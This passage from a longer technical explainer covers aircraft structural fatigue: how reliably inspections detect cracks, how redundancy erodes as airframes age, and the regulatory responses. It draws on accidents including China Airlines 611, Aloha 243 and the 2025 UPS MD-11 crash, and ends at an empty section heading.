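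In 2018 TAMCSWG reported that all its members thought the ability to survive large damage was important to safety, but that they could not agree on one enforceable standard to cover so many different company practices. It recommended limiting further work to single load paths. Two airlines wanted to continue work on redundant structure as well, but accepted the recommendation so that the group could reach agreement. TAMCSWG (2020) reported on single load paths, and by June 2024 the group had completed its tasks and suspended its work.

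### What the rule requires

The text that the FAA filed in 2013 requires manufacturers to show that they will avoid catastrophic failure from "fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects, or accidental damage" throughout an aircraft's operational life. In 2018, TAMCSWG quoted the same sentence as the current requirement. The sentence states the result a manufacturer must achieve and does not mention a spare load path.

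The rule does require fail-safety indirectly. Manufacturers must provide evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that widespread fatigue damage will not occur during the aircraft's planned life. The FAA defines such damage as cracking extensive enough that the structure can no longer keep its required strength after a partial failure. This definition makes sense only for a structure that could survive a partial failure when new, so the requirement protects redundancy where a manufacturer has provided it. The FAA's 2011 guidance also does not let manufacturers rely on inspections alone where widespread fatigue damage is likely.

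But neither provision requires a manufacturer to add a second member. If a critical part has only one load path and inspectors miss the crack, nothing else can carry its load.

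## Whether inspections find cracks in time

In the worked example, the inspection interval depended on inspectors reliably finding a crack once its half-length a reached 10 mm. In practice, inspectors sometimes miss a crack of that size and sometimes find a much smaller one. Engineers therefore rate an inspection by its probability of detection, the chance that it finds a crack of a given size.

### Measuring detection

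To measure this probability, researchers give many inspectors the same set of specimens. Some contain cracks of known length and others have none, and the inspectors do not know which. The researchers count how often inspectors find cracks of each size and fit a curve to the results.

One common curve assumes that the odds of finding a crack (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) rise as a power of its size:

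P/(1 − P) = (a/a₅₀)^β

P is the probability of detection, a₅₀ is the size at which inspectors find half the cracks, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose inspectors of the sheet in the worked example find half the cracks when a is 4 mm and 90% when it is 10 mm. Then β is about 2.4, and they find 16% of cracks when a is 2 mm and 98% when it is 20 mm.

The probability of finding a crack approaches 100% as crack size increases, but AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary* (NDI stands for non-destructive inspection) confirms that no practical crack size is certain to be found. Aircraft engineers usually quote the size that inspectors find 90% of the time, called a90. Because a trial can only estimate a90, engineers often use a more cautious figure, a90/95, which is the size at which the trial gives 95% confidence that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks.

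Showing with 95% confidence that an inspector detects 90% of cracks takes many specimens. According to AFGROW, NASA tests its suppliers' inspectors on cracks of a single size. An inspector who detects only 90% of those cracks has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding 29 out of 29, so a perfect score on 29 is just enough to meet the standard. After one miss, the inspector needs to find 45 out of 46. Even an inspector who detects 95% of the cracks has only a 23% chance of a perfect score on 29.

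The Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve, which is more useful for planning inspections. But cracked specimens are expensive to obtain and measure, so researchers often reuse them. If 12 inspectors each check the same 30 cracks, the trial produces 360 results from only 30 cracks. Koo, Kwon and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment of Non-Destructive Inspection Using Additively Manufactured Artificial Defect Specimens*, addressed the shortage by 3D-printing specimens with artificial defects.

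### What the trials found

The best-known early trial was a US Air Force study nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel", which Lockheed-Georgia ran from 1974 to 1978 (Singh, *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift*, 2014). The researchers assessed inspectors at Air Force facilities, and according to AFGROW, the results showed that inspection needed to become more reliable.

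AFGROW also gives approximate lower limits for the crack sizes that each method can reliably detect:

| Method | Manual (inches) | Automated (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy currents, near the surface | 0.030 to 0.040 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Fluorescent dye, on the surface | 0.075 to 0.100 | 0.060 to 0.075 |
| Ultrasound, below the surface | 0.032 to 0.064 | 0.016 to 0.032 |

The ultrasound figures come from drilled holes, which may be easier to detect than cracks. Well-trained inspectors can reach these limits on some structures in good working conditions, but most routine inspections do not aim to find cracks this small. Automation helps eddy-current inspection most, cutting the detectable size to between a third and an eighth of the manual figure.

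Tests on airliner joints gave less impressive figures. *Inspection reliability of a Nortec-30 Eddyscan system* (1994), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, reported high confidence that this eddy-current system could detect cracks of 0.06 to 0.07 inch under countersunk fasteners, the kind of place where a KC-135's crack became critical out of sight. In 1998 the FAA reported tests of several advanced eddy-current systems on riveted skin joints. Some could reliably detect cracks as small as 0.040 inch, slightly smaller than the Air Force's standard flaw of 0.05 inch, and raised false alarms less than 1% of the time.

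These tests mainly show what the equipment can do, but detection in a hangar also depends on the inspector. The FAA funds a test centre called AANC, which Sandia runs. AANC's *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* describes an experiment on how reliably airlines find cracks in lap joints, where two sheets of fuselage skin overlap. In a later AANC trial of visual inspection, twelve experienced inspectors examined the same areas of a Boeing 737 with the same written instructions, so any differences in their findings came from the inspectors and their working methods. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) described a British study of how working conditions affected inspectors looking for simulated cracks in a lap joint.

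Even a low false-alarm rate can make inspectors less attentive. Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 rivet holes, one of which is cracked, with equipment that finds 90% of cracks and gives a false alarm at 1% of sound holes. The inspector will get about 100 false alarms and probably one real one. After enough false alarms, an inspector can easily assume that the next one is false too. This may be one cause of the complacency that Tiffany and colleagues warn about among inspectors who never find a crack.

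Trials probably understate how often inspectors miss cracks, because inspectors in a trial know that some of the specimens are cracked. An inspector in a hangar may have checked the same joint for years and found nothing.

### When every check misses the same crack

If each inspection finds 90% of cracks and the inspections are independent, the chance that three in a row miss the same crack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

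But repeated inspections may miss a crack for the same reason. A plate may cover the crack, or the written instructions may send every inspector to the wrong side of a joint. AFGROW also notes that signal strength varies among cracks of the same size, so a crack that gave a faint signal at the first inspection will probably give a faint one at the next.

Suppose a fixed share of cracks is invisible to the method in use, however often inspectors apply it, and they find enough of the others to keep the overall detection rate for one inspection at 90%. The share of cracks they never find is then:

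| Cracks the method cannot see | Missed by three checks | Missed by six checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

A trial in which each inspector checked each crack once would give the same 90% detection rate in all three cases. If one crack in 100 is invisible, three inspections miss about eleven times as many cracks as a calculation that assumes independence predicts, and six inspections would miss almost as many as three.

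The difference matters more when cracks are common in a fleet. After the Lusaka crash, operators found cracked tailplane spars in 38 Boeing 707s. If one crack in 1,000 goes undetected through three inspections, the chance of missing at least one of 38 is about 4%, but if one in 93 does, the chance is about a third.

### Six assumptions

When the Air Force adopted damage tolerance in the early 1970s, its engineers believed that inspections could protect a part without a backup indefinitely. They expected old aircraft to become too expensive to inspect and repair before they became dangerous. Tiffany and colleagues list six assumptions behind this belief:

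1. Engineers have identified every place where a critical crack could form.
2. They have designed an inspection that can detect cracks at each of those places.
3. The inspectors have enough training to carry it out.
4. Maintenance crews perform every required inspection.
5. The inspections reliably find every crack before it becomes critical.
6. The repair depots have enough money and skilled staff to keep up as the work grows.

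They write that these assumptions "are now believed to be false", citing a 2007 conference paper. Gallagher and Babish, two of the three, also co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent source. Most of the assumptions are claims about every place, every inspection or every crack, so a few exceptions are enough to make them false. It would be more useful to know how often the assumptions fail.

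Safety at any one place depends on all six assumptions, so even rare failures add up. If each assumption held at 99% of critical places, and the failures were unrelated, all six would hold at only about 94% of them. About one place in 17 would lack the protection engineers thought it had.

Tiffany and colleagues make this criticism of single load paths. The same weaknesses can cause inspections to miss cracks in a structure with crack-stopping features, as happened with a Boeing 747 in 2002.

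### China Airlines Flight 611

On 25 May 2002 a China Airlines 747-200 flying from Taipei to Hong Kong broke up at 34,900 feet over the Taiwan Strait, killing all 225 people on board. Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council concluded in *In-Flight Breakup Over the Taiwan Strait Northeast of Makung, Penghu Island* (2005) that the rear fuselage had very probably failed at a 22-year-old repair.

The aircraft's tail had scraped the runway at Hong Kong in February 1980. The airline fitted a temporary patch the next day and a permanent one in May. For the permanent repair, Boeing's manual required mechanics to cut out the damaged skin and rivet on a plate, called a doubler, that extended well beyond the damage. The mechanics left the scratched skin in place and used a doubler that was too small. Some scratches lay just outside the outermost row of rivets, where the doubler's edge hid them but did not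 reinforce the skin.

Fatigue cracks grew from the scratches. The largest single crack was 15.1 inches long, with many smaller ones near it. The investigators calculated that the skin would fail under normal loads once a continuous crack reached 58 inches. Rubbing marks on the doubler and regular marks on the broken metal suggested that a crack at least 71 inches long existed before the aircraft broke up.

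Inspectors had examined the area from inside several times, the last about four years before the crash, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-200*. But the cracks started on the outer surface and grew inwards, so they would not have been visible from inside until they had gone through the skin. From outside, the doubler covered them and stopped the cracked skin from bulging. The Aviation Safety Council found that a high-frequency eddy-current test from outside would have missed them too, however often it was done, because it cannot detect cracks through a doubler.

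An internal inspection might have found the cracks if they had already broken through. The airline was due to check the area for corrosion in November 1997 but did it 13 months late, because its computer scheduled work by flight hours and the aircraft was flying less than expected. During the 1998 check, inspectors first examined the bottom of the fuselage before it had been cleaned. The airline also had no lighting standard for structural inspections. The Aviation Safety Council listed the late inspection and the uncleaned area as risks rather than causes, because it could not establish when the cracks had broken through.

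The clearest missed warning came in November 2001, when the airline photographed the repairs on the aircraft for a survey. The photographs show stains near the doubler. Cabin air leaking through a crack carries dirt that leaves such stains, so they were a sign of possible damage underneath. The aircraft flew for another six months. According to the FAA, maintenance staff either had not been trained to recognise such signs or did not see what they meant.

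Several of the six assumptions did not hold for this aircraft. One required inspection was late, the external test could not have detected the crack, and staff did not act on the stains. But the accident began with a bad repair, and the FAA argues that inspection programmes are not designed to catch such damage. The programmes' designers assume that an aircraft leaves the factory in good condition and ages much like others of its type. A faulty repair can make one aircraft fail much sooner than the rest of the fleet would.

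In an earlier case, a Japan Airlines 747 crashed in 1985 after a badly repaired bulkhead at the rear of its cabin burst, and 520 people died. Mechanics had cut a reinforcing strap to make it easier to fit, and part of the faulty repair was hidden from one side.

### The rules on repairs

In 2003 the FAA ordered operators of all 747s to look for old repairs in the part of the fuselage that had failed on Flight 611. For some doublers (repair plates), operators had to remove the plate and examine the skin beneath. For others, they could use a lower-frequency eddy-current test from inside or a detailed visual check from outside, checking larger doublers more often. If an inspection found scratches, the operator had to remove the doubler within 1,000 flights or 18 months, whichever came first.

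A broader rule followed in 2007. Inspection programmes based on damage tolerance covered aircraft as the manufacturers had built them, but "often do not apply to repairs and alterations", according to the Federal Register's *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007), the official notice of the rule. A 2005 rule had already told airlines to allow for the effects of repairs on fatigue by December 2010. But the manufacturers owned much of the data that airlines needed. The 2007 rule required manufacturers and other companies with approved designs to provide:

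- lists of the structure where fatigue could contribute to a catastrophic failure;
- inspection methods and times for the repairs and alterations they had published;
- guidelines for evaluating other repairs;
- a timetable for doing this work.

Flight 611 did not lead to this rule. The FAA says it issued no general regulation in response to the accident, although the industry became more alert to scratches on pressurised skin. The FAA lists the wider ageing-aircraft programme among its responses to the 1988 Aloha Airlines 737 accident.

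The 2007 rule filled a gap, because a repair changes how the skin carries load and can create new places for cracks to start. But an inspection time calculated for a correct repair will be too late for a bad one, and a doubler that looks sound can hide scratches that a mechanic should have removed. China Airlines had already begun a repair assessment programme when it photographed the stains, but the survey would have helped only if someone had investigated them.

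### More inspections or different ones

The simple calculation, with three chances at 90% each, underestimates the chance of finding a crack in one respect, because cracks grow between inspections and become easier to find. In the worked example, inspectors check every 8,400 flights. If a crack reaches a = 10 mm just after one inspection, a will be 17 mm at the next and 35 mm at the one after. On the detection curve above, inspectors miss about 3% of cracks at 17 mm and 0.5% at 35 mm. If the misses are independent, inspectors miss the crack both times about once in 6,000 cases, and they have a third chance to find it shortly before the sheet breaks.

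Shorter inspection intervals give more chances to find a crack, and automated equipment can find cracks earlier. Both work well against ordinary lapses, such as an inspector being tired or holding the probe at the wrong angle, but they do little if the inspection method cannot detect the crack.

A different inspection method can find cracks that the usual one cannot. Suppose one crack in 100 is invisible to the usual inspection, as in the table. If the last of the three inspections instead uses a method that finds 90% of all cracks, including 90% of these, the share of cracks that inspectors never find falls from one in 93 to about one in 550. Removing the doubler, which the 2003 order required in some cases, has the same purpose, as does the Air Force's cold proof test.

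Tiffany and colleagues also want to keep inspection, but make it more reliable. They would add an age limit for parts without a backup, after which operators must modify or replace the part if the risk has become too high. The age limit brings back some of the logic of safe life, because if cracks become common enough, even good inspectors will eventually miss a dangerous one.

Inspection works best when it only has to find large cracks. The Air Force found fatigue cracks in a fitting that joins the C-130 transport's outer wing to its centre wing. At each bolt hole, a crack grew to about 0.085 inch, then ran across that section of the fitting and stopped at about 2 inches. Inspectors struggled to find the small cracks but could easily find the 2-inch ones with their existing equipment. Engineers calculated that three neighbouring sections would have to break before the fitting became weaker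 than the rules allowed. The Air Force could therefore keep the aircraft flying while it began replacing the oldest fittings, as long as inspectors found each broken section before two more failed beside it.

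## Whether redundancy survives ageing

The Air Force's plan for the C-130 fittings was sound only while three neighbouring sections were unlikely to be broken at the same time. Simultaneous breaks are unlikely in a young fitting. But the sections are made of the same metal, carry similar loads and have made the same number of flights, so they tend to crack at about the same age.

Early fail-safe rules took no account of ageing. According to the FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011), aircraft certified as fail-safe had an "indefinite life", which some engineers objected to early on. In the early 1970s Britain's Civil Aviation Authority set operating limits for certain fail-safe types, including 60,000 flight hours for the Boeing 707. The Dan-Air 707 crashed near Lusaka well before it reached that limit.

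Age makes little difference to some of the threats that redundancy covers. An engine fragment or a bursting oxygen bottle damages one place at one moment, and the structure around it is unaffected. Fatigue works on every member at once. In the earlier safe-life example, parts typically lasted 40,000 flights, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logarithm of life. If a load path and its backup are both parts of this kind, the chance that both have failed rises very steeply with age:

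| Flights | Share of parts that have failed | Chance that a part and its backup have both failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.13% | 1 in 600,000 |
| 20,000 | 6.6% | 1 in 230 |
| 30,000 | 27% | 1 in 14 |

Tripling the age makes a double failure about 40,000 times as likely. This calculation still underestimates the risk, because it treats the two parts as independent at any given age. When one part cracks, its neighbour takes on more load and cracks sooner.

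### Cracks in one element and in its neighbours

Multiple-site damage is fatigue cracking at several places in the same structural element, for example along a line of rivet holes where two skin panels overlap. Multiple-element damage is fatigue cracking in similar adjacent elements, such as frames or stringers. Either becomes widespread fatigue damage when the cracks are large and dense enough that the structure no longer has its required residual strength.

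Multiple-element damage threatens structures with several load paths. In the earlier example of a wing with five equal planks, the wing can carry 120% of limit load with one plank broken, but only 90% with two. Losing one plank raises the stress in the other four by a quarter, even if they share the load equally, and this cuts their critical crack size by 36%. A crack in one of them that was harmless before can then break a second plank.

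Multiple-site damage threatens fuselages that rely on crack arrest. A long crack that reaches a strap may stop in a rivet hole. If small cracks have already grown from that hole and the next ones, the long crack has sharp crack tips ahead of it and less sound metal to break through.

Tiffany and colleagues cite tests on riveted aluminium panels that Jim Maclin of Boeing reported in 1991. Cracks of about 0.02 to 0.04 inch at the fastener holes ahead of an arrested crack reduced the panels' residual strength by 20 to 30%. In Boeing's 737 tests, new fuselage sections stopped a 40-inch crack at up to 1.22 times normal pressure. A 20 to 30% reduction would lower that to between 0.85 and 0.98 times normal pressure, less than the fuselage carries on an ordinary flight. The sections may have been stronger than the tests showed, but the comparison shows that cracks this small could use up the margin.

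Inspectors cannot dependably find cracks this small, which are about half the size that Sandia's trials showed to be reliably detectable.

Small cracks can also join up, which undermines the calculation of inspection intervals. In the worked example, a single crack took about 25,000 flights to grow from a = 10 mm to its critical size, so the inspection interval was set at 8,400 flights. If ten neighbouring holes, 25 mm apart, each have the same crack, the cracks meet when a reaches 12.5 mm, which by the formula takes only about 3,800 flights. They then form one crack about 25 cm long, already above the critical length of 23 cm. At the old interval, more than half of such rows would go from detectable to broken without an inspection. In practice the cracks would join even sooner, because they speed each other's growth as they get close.

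### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot length of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 after it levelled off at 24,000 feet between Hilo and Honolulu with 95 people on board. The rush of air swept out a flight attendant, who died, and eight other people were seriously injured. The passengers were wearing their seat belts, and the captain landed on Maui. One passenger later reported that she had noticed a crack along a row of rivets near the door as she boarded but had not told the crew.

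The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than Boeing's design objective of 75,000. It had flown only 35,496 hours, so its average flight lasted about 24 minutes.

The fuselage failed along a lap joint beside the tenth stringer on the left side. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* describes how Boeing made these joints on the first 291 aircraft of the type. The edge of one skin panel overlapped the next by about three inches, and an adhesive and three rows of rivets held them together. Boeing intended the adhesive to carry the pressure load. The adhesive cured at room temperature, so workers had to keep it as cold as dry ice until just before they used it. Some batches cured too early, moisture condensed in some joints, and some areas never bonded. In service, water crept into the gaps, corroded the metal and opened the joints further.

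Where the adhesive failed, the rivets took the load. The recess for each rivet head went through the full thickness of the upper skin, leaving a knife edge at the bottom where the stress was very high. Cracks therefore began at many neighbouring rivets.

Boeing knew about much of this. Airlines reported corrosion in the joints in 1970, and Boeing told them to seal the joints, which only partly worked. It changed the design in 1972, starting with the 292nd aircraft. In 1974 airlines began to report that tear straps were coming unstuck, and Boeing advised them to check the joints for fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet found any. By 1987 airlines had found cracks beside the fourth stringer on both sides and the tenth and fourteenth on the right. Boeing upgraded its bulletin to an alert that covered six joints on each side, but the FAA made the inspections compulsory only for the joint beside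 the fourth stringer on each side. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had considered statistics on where cracks were most likely and the amount of work involved.

The FAA's extra inspections for older aircraft did not cover the skin either, so they missed the cracks that made the fuselage unsafe. The programme left out structure where damage would be obvious, and its planners included the skin in that category because they assumed that a cracked skin would flap open and let the pressure out safely. Tests and service experience had seemed to support this assumption.

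Aloha's own maintenance was poor. The airline did its heaviest check every 15,000 flight hours, and Boeing recommended every 20,000. But Aloha's aircraft made about twice as many flights per flight hour as Boeing had assumed, so they flew about one and a half times as many flights between checks as Boeing intended, and flights are the count that matters for a pressurised cabin. The American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), criticised the programme for not allowing for this. Aloha also split the check into 52 packages and did parts of it overnight, when mechanics knew that each aircraft had to fly the next morning.

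The airline got little from the inspections that the FAA did require. An eddy-current inspection, done when it was due, would have detected the cracks that investigators found on the joint beside the fourth stringer on the right. Records were missing, so investigators could not tell whether inspectors had done it badly or not at all. Tiffany and colleagues say that nobody carried out the recommended inspections on the joint that failed. After the accident, almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet had signs of trouble along its lap joints, such as bulging skin and popped rivets, and the airline scrapped two more aircraft. Pilots and mechanics had come to accept such signs as normal.

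In *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the airline's failure to detect the damage. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring inspection of every joint, and both Boeing and the FAA for never settling on a permanent repair.

The NTSB's emphasis on maintenance is fair, but a fail-safe fuselage is supposed to survive a missed crack. Boeing had designed this one to stop a running crack at about 40 inches, and the opening was more than five times as long. The NTSB believed that fatigue cracks, unstuck tear straps or a combination of the two had prevented the safe decompression Boeing intended. Tiffany and colleagues put more weight on the cracks. In their account, small cracks had linked into a long one, and the straps and frames could not stop it because there were other cracks at the rivet holes several frame bays ahead. Under either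 explanation, the years in service that produced the first crack had also left the structure unable to contain it.

The safe landing is weak evidence that the design worked. The remaining structure held together for the descent, but no calculation or test had shown that it would with 18 feet of the cabin roof missing. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, instead treats the landing as strong justification for damage-tolerant design.

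### Corrosion and a firefighting aircraft

Corrosion can remove redundancy in the same way. In August 1981 a Far Eastern Air Transport Boeing 737 broke up over Taiwan. Corrosion had eaten away more than 70% of the skin's thickness over a wide area of the lower fuselage and had badly damaged the frames, so the frames could not have stopped a crack in the skin.

Widespread fatigue also destroyed a Lockheed C-130A on 17 June 2002. It was dropping fire retardant near Walker, California, under contract to the US Forest Service, when both wings came off as it pulled up. All three crew died. Two cracks had started at fastener holes in the lower wing skin, hidden under a reinforcing plate, and had joined into a single crack about 12 inches long. The inspection manual had no specific check for cracks in those holes.

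Lockheed had estimated in the 1970s that half of all C-130A centre wings would need major repair or replacement by 19,384 flight hours. One C-130A, later used for firefighting, had already passed that age when the Air Force retired it, and it crashed at 21,863 hours. Lockheed later estimated that firefighting was hard enough on the wing to require inspections 12 times as often as ordinary military transport flying did, but the operator had not shortened the intervals. Lockheed calculated that cracks in several places and several structural elements had cut the wing's strength to about half of limit load.

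Tiffany and colleagues name only Aloha and this C-130A as major accidents directly due to widespread fatigue damage. They attribute the small number to operators replacing or retiring structure in time. For example, the Air Force replaced centre wings in early C-130s in the late 1960s and had retired its C-141 transports by 2006, partly because of this threat.

The problem has not gone away. On 26 October 2010 an airliner with 160 people on board lost cabin pressure when its roof skin ruptured. It made an emergency landing in Miami, and nobody was hurt. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the fatigue cracks had begun at multiple places on the inside of the skin.

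### Testing a whole airframe

After the Aloha accident, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers test every new jet airliner type to at least twice its expected economic life, and do the same for existing types that had not been tested that far. It wanted them to use the results to identify where multiple-site damage could occur.

The FAA adopted the first part of this in Amendment 25-96, which took effect on 30 April 1998. Manufacturers of new types had to show, with "sufficient full-scale fatigue test evidence", that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within the aircraft's design service goal, the number of flights or hours it was designed for. They could finish the test after the type entered service, but until then no aircraft could make more than half as many flights as the test airframe had simulated.

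One critic objected that such tests had never predicted the widespread damage later found in a fleet. The FAA disagreed, but called the tests "indispensable, although admittedly incomplete". It also accepted that a two-lifetime test cannot guarantee that an aircraft will go one lifetime without widespread damage, because no test can reproduce how each aircraft was built and flown.

The FAA estimated that such a test would cost $540,000 per seat, or about $87.5 million for a 162-seat airliner. Spread over a fleet of 1,000, that is $87,500 per aircraft. Most large manufacturers already ran such tests, so much of this was not new spending. The FAA valued preventing one crash with no survivors at about $346 million.

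Testing one good airframe gave poor evidence about the F-111's rare flaw, but it gives much better evidence about widespread fatigue, which starts from the ordinary imperfections that every airframe has. A single test also covers thousands of rivet holes. But the test airframe still has to resemble the fleet. A test on an airframe with sound adhesive would not have shown how soon Aloha's joints would crack.

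Tiffany and colleagues consider calculations of when cracks will start "notoriously unreliable". They recommend that engineers take apart the test airframe, and later some of the most heavily used aircraft, and measure every crack. Engineers can then use crack-growth formulas to calculate the size of flaw that would have produced each crack, and how such flaws would grow under service loads. This gives an estimate of how many cracks of each size the fleet will have at any age, and so of when it will stop being fail-safe.

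The Air Force uses such estimates to set a limit. It considers a risk of structural loss above one in 100,000 per flight unacceptable, and for fail-safe structure it equates reaching that limit with the onset of widespread fatigue damage. If 100 aircraft each made 300 flights a year at that level of risk, the Air Force would expect to lose about one every three years.

### The limit of validity

The 1998 amendment applied only to new types and covered only the period up to the design service goal. Manufacturers had objected to the draft's phrase "design lifetime" because it implied that aircraft would have to be retired, and the FAA had agreed to change it.

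In December 1999 the FAA had already asked its industry advisory committee for rules that would stop large airliners from making more than a specified number of flights unless the operator had adopted an ageing-aircraft programme (FAA, 1999). The FAA proposed a rule in 2006, published the final version on 15 November 2010 and brought it into force on 14 January 2011.

The rule requires manufacturers to set a limit of validity for each model, in flights, flight hours or both. They must show that the aircraft will remain free of widespread fatigue damage up to that limit. Their evidence must include tests and analysis and, where available, service experience and the results of taking old aircraft apart. The limit becomes part of the operator's maintenance programme, and an aircraft that reaches it may not fly unless the FAA approves an extension, for which anyone may apply.

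The rule covers all new types of transport aircraft, and existing types of turbine-powered airliner above 75,000 pounds whose type certificates date from after 1 January 1958. AviationPros' *FAA Adopts “Comprehensive Solution” to Widespread Fatigue on Aging Aircraft* (2010) put the number registered in the United States at 4,198. According to AeroSafety World (2011), manufacturers had between 18 months and five years to comply, and operators a further two and a half to six years, so all the deadlines have passed. The rule remains in force. In July 2026 the FAA made editorial updates to its guidance, *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), in which it still tells operators to stop flying an aircraft that reaches its limit.

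The reasoning behind the rule moved away from relying on inspection. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) says that widespread damage is certain if an aircraft flies for long enough, and that cracks can start too small to find and then link up so quickly that the structure fails before the next inspection. Regulators and industry had agreed that replacing or modifying structure should be the main defence, with inspections as a supplement.

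A life limit had therefore returned to airliners, now for the whole structure instead of a single part. The FAA avoids the term, and AVweb wrote that the rule stopped short of requiring life limits but might amount to them in practice. The new limit differs from safe life in several ways:

| | Safe life | Limit of validity |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | One part | The metal structure of a whole model |
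| Guards against | Failure of that part | Many cracks at once |
| Inspections before the limit | Not relied on | Continue throughout |
| At the limit | Operator replaces the part | Operator grounds the aircraft, unless the FAA has extended the limit |

As its name suggests, a limit of validity marks how far the evidence goes, whereas a safe life is an estimate of when the metal will wear out. An operator can extend the limit by producing more evidence or by replacing the structure that would crack first.

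The FAA predicted that the limit would force only one aircraft to retire in 20 years, at a cost of about $3.8 million. If that is right, the rule has most of its effect before aircraft reach the limit. The FAA expected most manufacturers to choose limits that are safe only if operators first modify or inspect certain structure, and it planned to make that work compulsory. Airlines could then schedule the work instead of responding to emergency orders after someone found widespread cracking in service.

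The FAA kept the cost low partly by dropping its proposal that manufacturers also evaluate most repairs and alterations for widespread fatigue damage. The limit of validity is therefore based on the aircraft as manufactured, plus any changes the FAA has ordered. A limit for the 747 would not have accounted for the bad repair that brought down China Airlines Flight 611.

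## Failures at places nobody had listed

Damage tolerance protects only the principal structural elements on the manufacturer's list. Parts left off the list get no crack-growth calculation and no inspections based on one. On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo aircraft lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 15 people. The cracking began in a bearing that the manufacturer had not listed, although airlines had been finding broken bearings of the same type since 2002.

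### How a part gets onto the list

A principal structural element is a part that carries a significant share of the loads from flight, landing or cabin pressure, and whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Teresa Konopka, a systems safety engineer who has worked at Boeing, writes in AVweb's *Guest Post* that engineers usually classify parts by starting from a dangerous event, such as a loss of thrust, and tracing which systems and then which components could contribute to it.

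A part's classification determines how much attention it receives. The fatigue rule requires evaluation and inspections of principal structural elements. Other parts fall under general maintenance, where a mechanic may only look over the area from time to time.

This works well for a part whose failure would be immediately disastrous or would never matter. It works less well for a part whose failure is harmless at first but slowly damages something else. An engineer who removes that part from the calculation and finds that the rest can carry the load may reasonably leave it off the list. The danger appears only when the calculation covers thousands of later flights.

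### The bearing in the engine mount

The aircraft was a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, a three-engined type developed from the DC-10. Two of its engines hang under the wings from structures called pylons. At the back of each pylon, two metal fittings bolted together end in a pair of lugs, one in front of the other. A single bearing, a steel ball in a steel collar called the race, sits inside both lugs. A bolt through the ball holds the lugs to a bracket under the wing.

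The race had a groove around its inner surface to carry grease. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, reported that fatigue cracks had started all the way around the edge of this groove. Fatigue covered about 75% of the broken surface, and the race had split into a front ring and a rear ring.

Rosenblatt explains in *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds* that the split left the load unevenly divided between the two lugs, which eventually cracked. Each lug broke in two places. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* found fatigue cracks at three of the four breaks and only sudden overload at the fourth, in the forward lug. Soon after the nose lifted for take-off, the engine and pylon tore away and passed over the fuselage. The aircraft rose about 30 feet, hit a warehouse roof and crashed into an industrial area.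 All three crew members died, as did 12 people on the ground, one of them 51 days later.

Boeing, which became responsible for the MD-11 when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, believed that if one lug failed, the other would hold. This is fail-safe reasoning, and it requires the second lug to be sound when the first breaks. But the same broken race had loaded both lugs wrongly, and both had fatigue cracks, so they were not independent load paths.

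As an illustration, suppose each lug carries half the load, and engineers calculate that a crack would take 30,000 flights to become critical. If the race breaks and one lug starts to carry three-quarters of the load, its stress rises by half. Under the Paris law with m = 3, crack growth is proportional to the cube of the stress, so the crack grows 3.4 times as fast and reaches the same length in about 8,900 flights. The critical length also falls to 44% of what it was, so the crack becomes critical even sooner. The original analysis of the lugs is therefore valid only while the bearing is intact.

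Rohr, which supplied the pylon, did the damage-tolerance analysis during the MD-11's development. It classed the lugs as principal structural elements (PSEs) but not the bearing, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). At the NTSB's hearing in May 2026, an FAA witness accepted that a broken bearing does not directly break the lugs, but said that it appeared to reduce their resistance to fatigue and "therefore it should be considered a PSE" (AVweb, *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, 2026).

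### Inspections on the accident aircraft

The aircraft had made 21,043 flights. The NTSB's preliminary report gives the state of the checks on its left rear mount:

| Task | When due | Last done |
|---|---|---|
| General and detailed visual inspections | Every 72 months | 28 October 2021 |
| Greasing of the bearing | Every 24 months or 4,800 hours | 18 October 2025 |
| Special detailed inspection of the lugs | First at 29,200 flights | Never |
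| Special detailed inspection of the wing bracket | First at 28,000 flights | Never |

UPS had not missed any of these. Mechanics had greased the bearing 17 days before the crash, but a mechanic greasing a bearing is not necessarily looking for a displaced race. Boeing had told the FAA that airlines alternated the general and detailed visual checks, so someone would look at the mount every 30 months. UPS had done both on the same day, and its interval was longer than the 60 months Boeing had assumed, so neither check was due again until October 2027.

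The first special inspection of the lugs was originally due at 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the thresholds for a group of 104 principal structural elements on the MD-11, including the lugs, and the FAA agreed to about 29,200 flights for the lugs. Under the old threshold, inspectors would have examined the lugs at least 1,143 flights before the accident.

They might have found the damage, but the NTSB has not published a date for when the race broke or an estimate of how quickly the lugs cracked afterwards. If the lugs cracked within a few hundred flights, an inspection at 19,900 could have passed them as sound. It would have been more likely to find the broken race, if the race had already failed by then.

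Boeing based its request on a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's certification. Konopka lists five broken races that airlines had found before the request, after between 6,058 and 13,650 flights, all less than half the new threshold. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures". An FAA witness said the agency relies on the applicant for the supporting data.

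### Ten broken races before Louisville

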